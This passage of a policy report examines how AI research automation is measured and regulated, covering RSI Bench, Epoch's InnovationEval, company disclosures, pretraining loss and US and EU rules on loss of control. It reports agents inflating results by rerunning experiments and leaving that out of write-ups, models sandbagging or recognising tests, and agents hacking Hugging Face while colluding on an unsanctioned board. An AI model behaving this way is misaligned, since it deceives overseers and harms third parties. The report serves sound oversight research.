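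The network published points of consensus and open questions about evaluation in February 2026, and met in Seoul that July to continue work on best practice. Common methods would be particularly useful for tests of AI research, where the setup can change a score as much as the model does, as the American results of 2024 showed. Institutes could compare their results if they used the same time limits, computing budgets and number of attempts. The network has not announced a joint test of AI research skill.

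### The British and American institutes compared

The British and American institutes differ most in the concerns they name. UK AISI has listed loss of control since 2023, and by November 2026 it was writing explicitly about recursive self-improvement. The American centre's remit mentions neither. British officials who want to test how well AI systems can do AI research can give oversight as the reason, while American officials have to rely on national competition, misuse or the open-ended "such as" in their remit.

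CAISI gives scores for named models on named software benchmarks, but none of its recent reports includes an AI research task. UK AISI charts AI research in the Trends Report but doesn't identify the models, although it names models in other work, such as its 2026 evaluations of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Neither institute has published a recent AI research score for a named frontier model, so outsiders can't use their work to check a developer's claim about self-improvement.

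UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The British Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Only part of that is for testing, so it can't be compared directly with CAISI's operating budget of about $15 million a year.

UK AISI and CAISI have similar legal powers. UK AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and in September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It tests models before and after release, sometimes with different safeguards from those in the public version, but a developer can decline. CAISI also depends on agreements with companies. Burnham's announcement gave UK AISI more prominence and a part in writing international standards, but no power to demand a model or a company's internal records.

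Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, raised the weakness of this arrangement at the same session. He told the committee that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He then asked whether the laboratories would accept the government's principles. Burnham answered that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, were themselves worried about the pace and the lack of guardrails.

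## Measuring automated AI research in 2026, and what the scores leave out

Without recent government scores for named models, outsiders have to rely on private testers and on what developers disclose. In late 2026 these two sources seemed to conflict. Agents working alone did poorly on the new research benchmarks, while the leading companies reported that agents were doing a fast-growing share of their research.

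### RSI Bench

On 2 December 2026 Scale, the company behind the DualChem benchmark, released RSI Bench, a set of tests named after recursive self-improvement. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in ten areas of AI development, from choosing training data to building better evaluators. About 60 AI researchers contributed to the tasks. As in the eight-hour training task, the agent starts with working code and has to improve it. It gets data, models, a script for checking its progress and up to 12 hours of computing on an H100, a specialised AI chip. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the testers copy its submission into a clean environment and score it on a test the agent has never seen.

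**gap closed = (agent's result − baseline) ÷ (best possible result − baseline)**

In Yi and Gosai's example, the starting code solves 11% of a task's problems. An agent that solved 74% would gain 63 of the 89 percentage points available, or 71%. US AISI used nearly the same formula with MLAgentBench in 2024, but usually set the top score at the best human result. Scale uses the theoretical best, such as perfect accuracy or zero prediction error, even where nobody could reach it.

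Scale tested 13 frontier models and gave each three attempts at every task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pre-training tasks, though agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, because they hypothesize that an agent capable of it would at least be proficient at these tasks. They attribute the failures to behaviour as much as technical skill, since agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts.

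The average is low partly because two researchers check that each task is still hard for frontier models before Scale adds it to the benchmark. There is also no human score for comparison, so nobody can say whether a good engineer with 12 chip-hours would close 30% of the gap or 60%.

The 6.2% may understate progress if the pre-training tasks count zero prediction error as the best possible result. Even a major advance would then earn a low score, because nobody can predict unseen text with certainty. Most people would call the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 a big step, but on OpenAI's own measure the error fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, which closes only 8% of the gap to zero.

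Scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, scored nearly five points more.

### Rediscovering a human-made method

RSI Bench specifies which piece of code the agent should improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to test agents on a whole research project, from the first idea to the final write-up. The agent is given a problem that a recent paper solved and must develop a new technique that works as well as the paper's. That earlier paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

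Epoch gave the task to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper. The models had no internet access, and each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, roughly 250 times RSI Bench's limit per attempt. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When compared at similar running times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

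Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so an agent can report the luckiest run. If chance typically moves a result by one point, the best of 20 identical runs will on average be almost two points too high. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate. A person has to check every result regardless, which takes back some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

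GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's full text. Both coming up with an idea and implementing it are therefore bottlenecks.

InnovationEval has so far used a single paper, and published methods are the successes among many human attempts, most of which go unreported. Another human team with the same brief and the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to match SDPO. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably do a research project alone, but the 15% figure does not mean they have 15% of a researcher's ability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a broader study from November with a similar result. Six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch's own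 work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### What the companies report

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* dates the figure to August and reports that it was 1% five months earlier.

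A task counts once Claude can do most of it, so an agent that goes from finishing 45% of a typical task to finishing 55% could have many more tasks counted at once. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore does not mean that Claude became 26 times as capable.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028.

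Companies have also asked their staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the staff survey behind the argument provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but for other reasons, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

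METR later got much deeper access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose redactions Liam Byrne raised in the British Parliament. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

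*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares this with Anthropic's policy, which defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the earlier pace, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already crossed it.

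### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published more of its data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for every token in a long text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of 0.99 for GPT-3.5,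 which means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. It reports a loss of 0.76, or a probability of about 47%, for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR the 13 models that OpenAI had measured on the same private sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

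A faster fall in loss does not show that AI caused it. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The earlier record fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement method. OpenAI admits that its code sample is small.

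The Anthropic finding faces a similar objection. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's models had doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful answers, a year later. Epoch AI likewise found that progress on three of its four capability measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, when coding agents were still too weak to be the cause.

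Both objections imply a one-time gain. If they are right, the pace should level off once the companies have caught up, whereas AI-driven research should keep increasing it. Another year or two of data would help settle this, but the acceleration would already have happened by then. In a July note, METR (2026) called such measures "intrinsically" lagging and added that estimating AI's share of progress requires separate estimates for human research and computing power. METR had evidence on AI's role at Anthropic that its critics lacked, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't judge it.

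### How both kinds of evidence could be right

A benchmark usually tests an agent alone, while a company reports what agents do when working with people. Anthropic's researchers can give Claude the tasks it does well, do the rest themselves, and notice when it is pursuing a bad idea. Sol worked alone in InnovationEval, so no researcher could tell it that its method was too slow.

The tasks also differ. Scale looks for problems that frontier models still fail, whereas a company's total includes the routine jobs that agents now do well, such as repairing a script or rerunning an experiment. An agent could handle a quarter of a developer's work without inventing anything. Companies can also use unreleased models and far more computing power, which could both make their agents look better than public ones on the same task.

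Incentives may contribute, since a company raising money benefits from a reputation for fast progress. But Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to rapid acceleration, which gives the company some reason to report less of it. Outsiders can't tell which pressure is stronger without records showing, for example, what share of experiments agents run and how carefully people check them. UK AISI's primer suggests officials would need such records.

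### From a share of the work to a speed

Neither a benchmark score nor the 26% figure is a measure of how fast research is going. To get from a share of the work to a speed, one needs to know how much time the rest takes:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Here f is the share of a project's time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before.

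Suppose Anthropic's 26% is a share of time, so f = 0.26. If Claude does that work twice as fast as people, the whole project goes 1.15 times as fast. If Claude does it ten times as fast, the project goes 1.31 times as fast. Even if Claude takes no time, the project still needs the other 74% of its original time, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what is happening at Anthropic. It assumes that:

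- the 26% measures the time people would have spent, not the number of tasks;
- the tasks follow one another, so that no two go on at once;
- people spend no time supervising Claude or correcting its mistakes;
- AI gives no help with the other 74%;
- the company keeps doing the same mix of work, although cheap agents would let it run experiments it used to skip.

Time spent on supervision would lower the overall speed-up, but help with the remaining work could raise it a lot. If Claude did its 26% of the work ten times as fast and helped people do the other 74% twice as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 2.5 (1 ÷ (0.37 + 0.026)).

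A benchmark score can't substitute for either quantity in the formula. An agent that closes 30% of a gap might save a week by finding an improvement overnight, or save no time because an engineer has to redo the work.

Speeding up researchers also speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Cotra notes that models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each contributes half and computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because the average of one and three is two. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for the required labour speed-up is four to nine times at the outset and perhaps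 ten by now, since the easiest ideas are found first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, though METR's doubts about self-reports apply here too.

The same reasoning in reverse implies that the 1.35 would make progress only 8% faster. The square root of 1.35 is about 1.16, and averaging that with computing power's unchanged rate of 1 gives 1.08. METR found an acceleration closer to 100%. Either AI helps with far more than the tasks it leads, or much of the acceleration came from something else, or the square-root rule is too pessimistic.

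### When progress would speed itself up

A one-time speed-up, even a large one, is different from a loop in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner. GovAI describes the case for such a loop: only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, while companies could run enough copies of an AI researcher to add the equivalent of millions, and those copies would help build better ones.

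Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. A number for each stage turns this into a simple condition:

- a is the percentage increase in research labour from a 1% increase in AI capability;
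- b is the percentage increase in research effort from 1% more labour, with computing power fixed;
- c is the percentage increase in capability from 1% more accumulated effort.

**Progress accelerates if a × b × c > 1.**

Each doubling of capability takes less time than the last if the value is above one, and more time if it is below one, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the AI researchers' ability.

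Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes six months. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1.5, the next two doublings take about 4.8 and 3.8 months. Now suppose the difficulty of ideas stays the same but computing power limits experiments, so that b is only 0.5. The product of a, b and c falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the next two doublings take about 6.7 and 7.6 months. These values are invented, but they show why people argue so much about computing power.

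On the strictest view of that limit, extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows faster too. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules this out, since labour had sped up and computing had not. His inference depends on METR's finding that AI caused the doubling. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later, and notes that some new methods may only show their value in larger training runs. METR's report that it foresaw no bottleneck is evidence against this, but not decisive.

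The evidence from 2026 also comes from a period of rapid growth in computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year. The condition assumes fixed computing power, but nobody has yet observed AI research at a frontier developer under that constraint. Davidson thinks the question could still go either way. He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-accelerating loop.

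### Tests that stop working

Tests of AI research become less reliable as models improve, partly because some tests become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a well-known exam for language models. Scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4, but only to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Once every new model scores near that ceiling, the test can no longer show how much better the latest one is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve.

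A weak test setup can also hide a model's ability. Scale ran each model with one set of tools, and a developer that spent months on better tools would probably get more out of the same model. The amount of output a model is allowed to produce matters too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative suggestion that models differ in how well they use extra output, which might explain why OpenAI's loss shows a sudden break in trend when two broad capability indexes do not.

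Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Scale has agents try to break each task's grader before it accepts the task, and it checks the records of test runs for broken rules. Epoch's researchers found inflated results by reviewing the agents' work themselves. This checking is slow and will get harder as agents produce more work per run.

Test results can also be less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. Three researchers writing for METR in November compared 19 alignment tests, which look for bad behaviour, with 36 capability tests, and found that recent models increasingly tell the two apart. This mainly weakens alignment tests, because a model that recognises one may behave better than it otherwise would. Capability scores could also be too low if models sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

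### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures partly for openness, but he also wants developers to use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a system in which each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

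Perplexity avoids some of the problems with research benchmarks. It doesn't rely on a small set of puzzles that models can master, and it gives a continuous score for every generation of models. The tester needs only the probabilities that the raw model assigns to a text, so no agent can stop early or look for shortcuts. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

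Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he saw drawbacks in a limit based on loss.

Pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit based on loss alone would have treated them as equals.

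Kaplan also expects a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress could continue this way, based on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If frontier companies followed the same pattern, a freeze on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, which could still be worthwhile. The slowdown might well be smaller, since a freeze would give companies a strong reason to put more effort into post-training.

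According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train their models. Progress might then jump once they moved past the limit.

Companies might also game the measure by artificially raising a model's perplexity. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. A company would need a less obvious method, but the limit applies to how badly a model predicts, and it is easy to make a model predict worse.

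Companies' results are hard to compare even if everyone is honest, because their models split text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI's test text is its own code, which rivals can't use. A government institute could write or buy a secret text, use it to test every company's models, and adjust for the differences in tokens, as Ivanov did. It would have to test each model straight after pre-training, before the company turns it into the finished product that institutes usually see.

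## Which orders, bills and codes name loss of control, 2025 to November 2026

No American law in force in late 2026 gave a government institute the right to test a model at any stage, including straight after pre-training, so officials depended on developers' consent. Legislators and the White House had produced many texts on frontier AI since 2025, and some mention loss of control. The clearest on this subject are a European code of practice, a Californian law and a Senate bill. The White House's 2026 texts are mostly about cyberattack.

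### The European code

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to show developers how they could comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Order 14110. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

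Every signatory to the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible sources includes deception, self-replication, self-improvement, and models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". A developer assessing loss of control under the code must therefore consider AI research skill as a possible cause. The founding document of Britain's institute made the same connection in 2023, but it said only that the institute might track the subject.

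The code also has a separate list of capabilities for developers to consider, including automating AI research. The eight-hour training task would be a reasonable way to measure that capability. Companies have to consider propensities as well. They normally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. Testing is compulsory in Europe and companies do most of it, but the Commission can also evaluate a model itself under the Act. The Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to impose fines from August 2026.

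The Act's coverage of internal deployment is less clear. The Act regulates models on the European market, and one of its recitals exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be covered. Lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses to build its successor and never sells.

The code partly works around this with a reporting requirement. For each model it puts on the market, a signatory must tell the EU's AI Office how it has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. UK AISI's primer suggests that officials need much the same information. But a general description could satisfy the clause without figures on how many experiments agents run or how much time they save.

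### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The last clause goes beyond misuse because it doesn't require an attacker or a criminal purpose.

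The phrase "loss of control" appears elsewhere in the act, in a list of incidents that developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. It counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that escaped its test environment and broke into someone else's server but hurt nobody. That would depend on whether the agent had deceived the developer in the process, and on how much the episode had raised the developer's estimate of the danger.

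SB 53 deals with internal deployment more directly than the European code does. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The act doesn't mention AI research automation or self-improvement, but a company that uses one model to help build the next could hardly describe its internal use honestly without discussing that work.

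The act makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. It doesn't prescribe any tests or give officials the right to run them. Several companies' frameworks already include thresholds for automated AI research, so California's attorney general can enforce what used to be voluntary promises to check models against those thresholds. A company can still rewrite its promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

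New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027.

### A Senate bill for compulsory tests

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which had not become law by December 2026. It would create a compulsory testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to take part before deploying them, and anyone who broke the rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

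Under the bill, the department would collect evidence on the likelihood of loss of control, "scheming behavior", weaponisation by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs. The definition of loss of control is very broad, covering any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates outside its intended scope. Read literally, that includes both an agent that disables its own shutdown mechanism and an agent that edits two files when told to edit one. Testers would need a measure of severity, such as the grades that Stix and colleagues proposed, to make a count of these incidents informative.

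The bill's definition of artificial superintelligence covers self-improvement, listing as one trait the capacity to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control. The department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage the development of such systems, and the bill mentions nationalisation as an option. Testing how well AI systems can do AI research would be an obvious part of that work.

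Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Officials could then run a model themselves, perhaps well before its release. They would learn less about how the company was using it, since these materials do not show how much human research the model has replaced. The bill would not stop internal use, because it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company.

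### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration first moved against state laws like California's SB 53. In December 2025 the president signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, describes the purpose as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

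The fact sheet accompanied Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which sets up a voluntary government review of models with strong hacking skills. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) links the order to software flaws that models such as Mythos had exposed, and reports that Trump had cancelled the release of another version more than a week earlier. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a previous draft would have asked companies for 90 days of access to their models before release. The signed order reduced this to at most 30 days.

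Much of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defence. It directs agencies to protect their own networks, creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and calls for ways to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The part on testing gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same date, they had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to covered models.

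The 30 days are counted back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners" rather than to the public. If a company planned to release a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, officials could have it from 1 September, three months before the public. Developers may also ask the government to assess models "under development". The government could therefore assess a model under the order during internal deployment, but only if the developer asked it to.

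The order does not mention loss of control, self-improvement or AI research automation, and it covers models based only on their hacking skill. A model that was excellent at machine-learning research but poor at finding software flaws would not be covered, although it might do far more to speed up its developer's next generation of models than one that was. In practice the two skills tend to improve together, so a model that could automate much of AI research would probably also cross the cyber threshold. Officials who had it for 30 days could then ask to run other tests, but they would need the developer's agreement because the order makes access subject to restrictions on use.

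The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". This provision is plainly about misuse. If an agent breaks into a system during a test without being told to, it is much harder to say who used it to do so.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered and must consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres such as MITRE's as assessors, since they already do secret work for these agencies and don't depend on AI developers for funding. This might well make the cyber results more reliable, but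 it wouldn't widen the set of capabilities that decide whether a model is covered.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and arranged to discuss it with companies at the White House the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details about its contents. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it.

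The order gives a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to do well on known tasks, or attackers could learn which skills worry officials. Those reasons apply less to the framework's general terms, such as how a company joins and how officials pick trusted partners. Smaller developers were unhappy, and critics warned that the federal government might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

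Because the framework is secret, outsiders also can't check whether it covers automated AI research. The officials who wrote it could have added tests that the order didn't require. But they had a 60-day deadline and the order mentions only cyber capabilities, so they probably didn't go far beyond those.

### The accord and order of 29 September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

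On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short accord on AI safety at the White House. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the American institute, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, and he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

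The companies promised four layers of checks. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports nearly all of the accord's wording, and neither "loss of control" nor "self-improvement" appears in it. The reporter uses the words "losing control" when describing the background, in which technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development to avoid that outcome. The accord's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same three areas as in CAISI's 2025 instructions.

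One clause goes beyond misuse, because in it the companies promise to stop their models from breaking into computer systems, or otherwise gaining entry to them, "in unintended ways". This covers what a model does unasked, and Mascellino connects it with incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The word "alignment" also suggests a concern with unasked behavior. The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should also cover unreleased models. A company could easily justify monitoring AI research skill under the accord, especially as the text refers to "areas like" the three it lists.

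A company could also comply without any control on the use of agents to build its next model. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended but does not decide what they should cover, so the auditor could find every existing control in order and never examine how the company uses agents. The European code avoids this problem by fixing the list of risks in advance.

The omission was probably not for lack of awareness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law,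 and the companies agreed to keep meeting to update their standards, so they could add automated research later.

The same day, Trump signed the order that renamed artificial intelligence, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Its reported provisions deal with terminology, and none of them names loss of control or self-improvement. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) explains that the order defines "super intelligence" by reference to the existing legal definition of AI, so the term presumably covers systems as simple as a spam filter. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* also concludes that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now.

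The order could matter more later because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). If Congress adopted a definition that covered all AI, a later law on superintelligence in the usual sense would need another word for its subject. Trump seemed to use the term both ways in early December. Giella reported him saying that the technology "sometimes ... might be too super", and then calling the new term "much more accurate" than the old one.

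The table compares these texts with the European code, the Californian law and the Senate bill.

| Text | Status | Risks it names | AI research automation or self-improvement | Internal deployment | Compulsory testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; voluntary, but tied to binding law | Loss of control, cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation | Both | Partly; companies report how they use a model to develop others | Yes, mostly by the developer |
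| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Evading control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and serious crime without oversight | Neither | Yes; companies send the state regular risk summaries | No prescribed tests, but companies must follow their own frameworks |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025; not law | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition, jobs | Self-improvement, as a trait of superintelligence | Partly; code and weights on request | Yes, by the Department of Energy |
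| Order 14409 | Signed June 2026 | Cyberattack | Neither | Only if the developer offers the model | No |
| Testing framework | Finalised August 2026; unpublished | Not public | Not public | Not public | No |
| "Super intelligence" order | Signed September 2026 | None in its reported provisions | Neither in its reported provisions | No | No |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; no legal force | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, unintended hacking | Neither in its reported wording | Yes; controls apply during training | No, but companies promise outside audits |

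### A statute for the American institute

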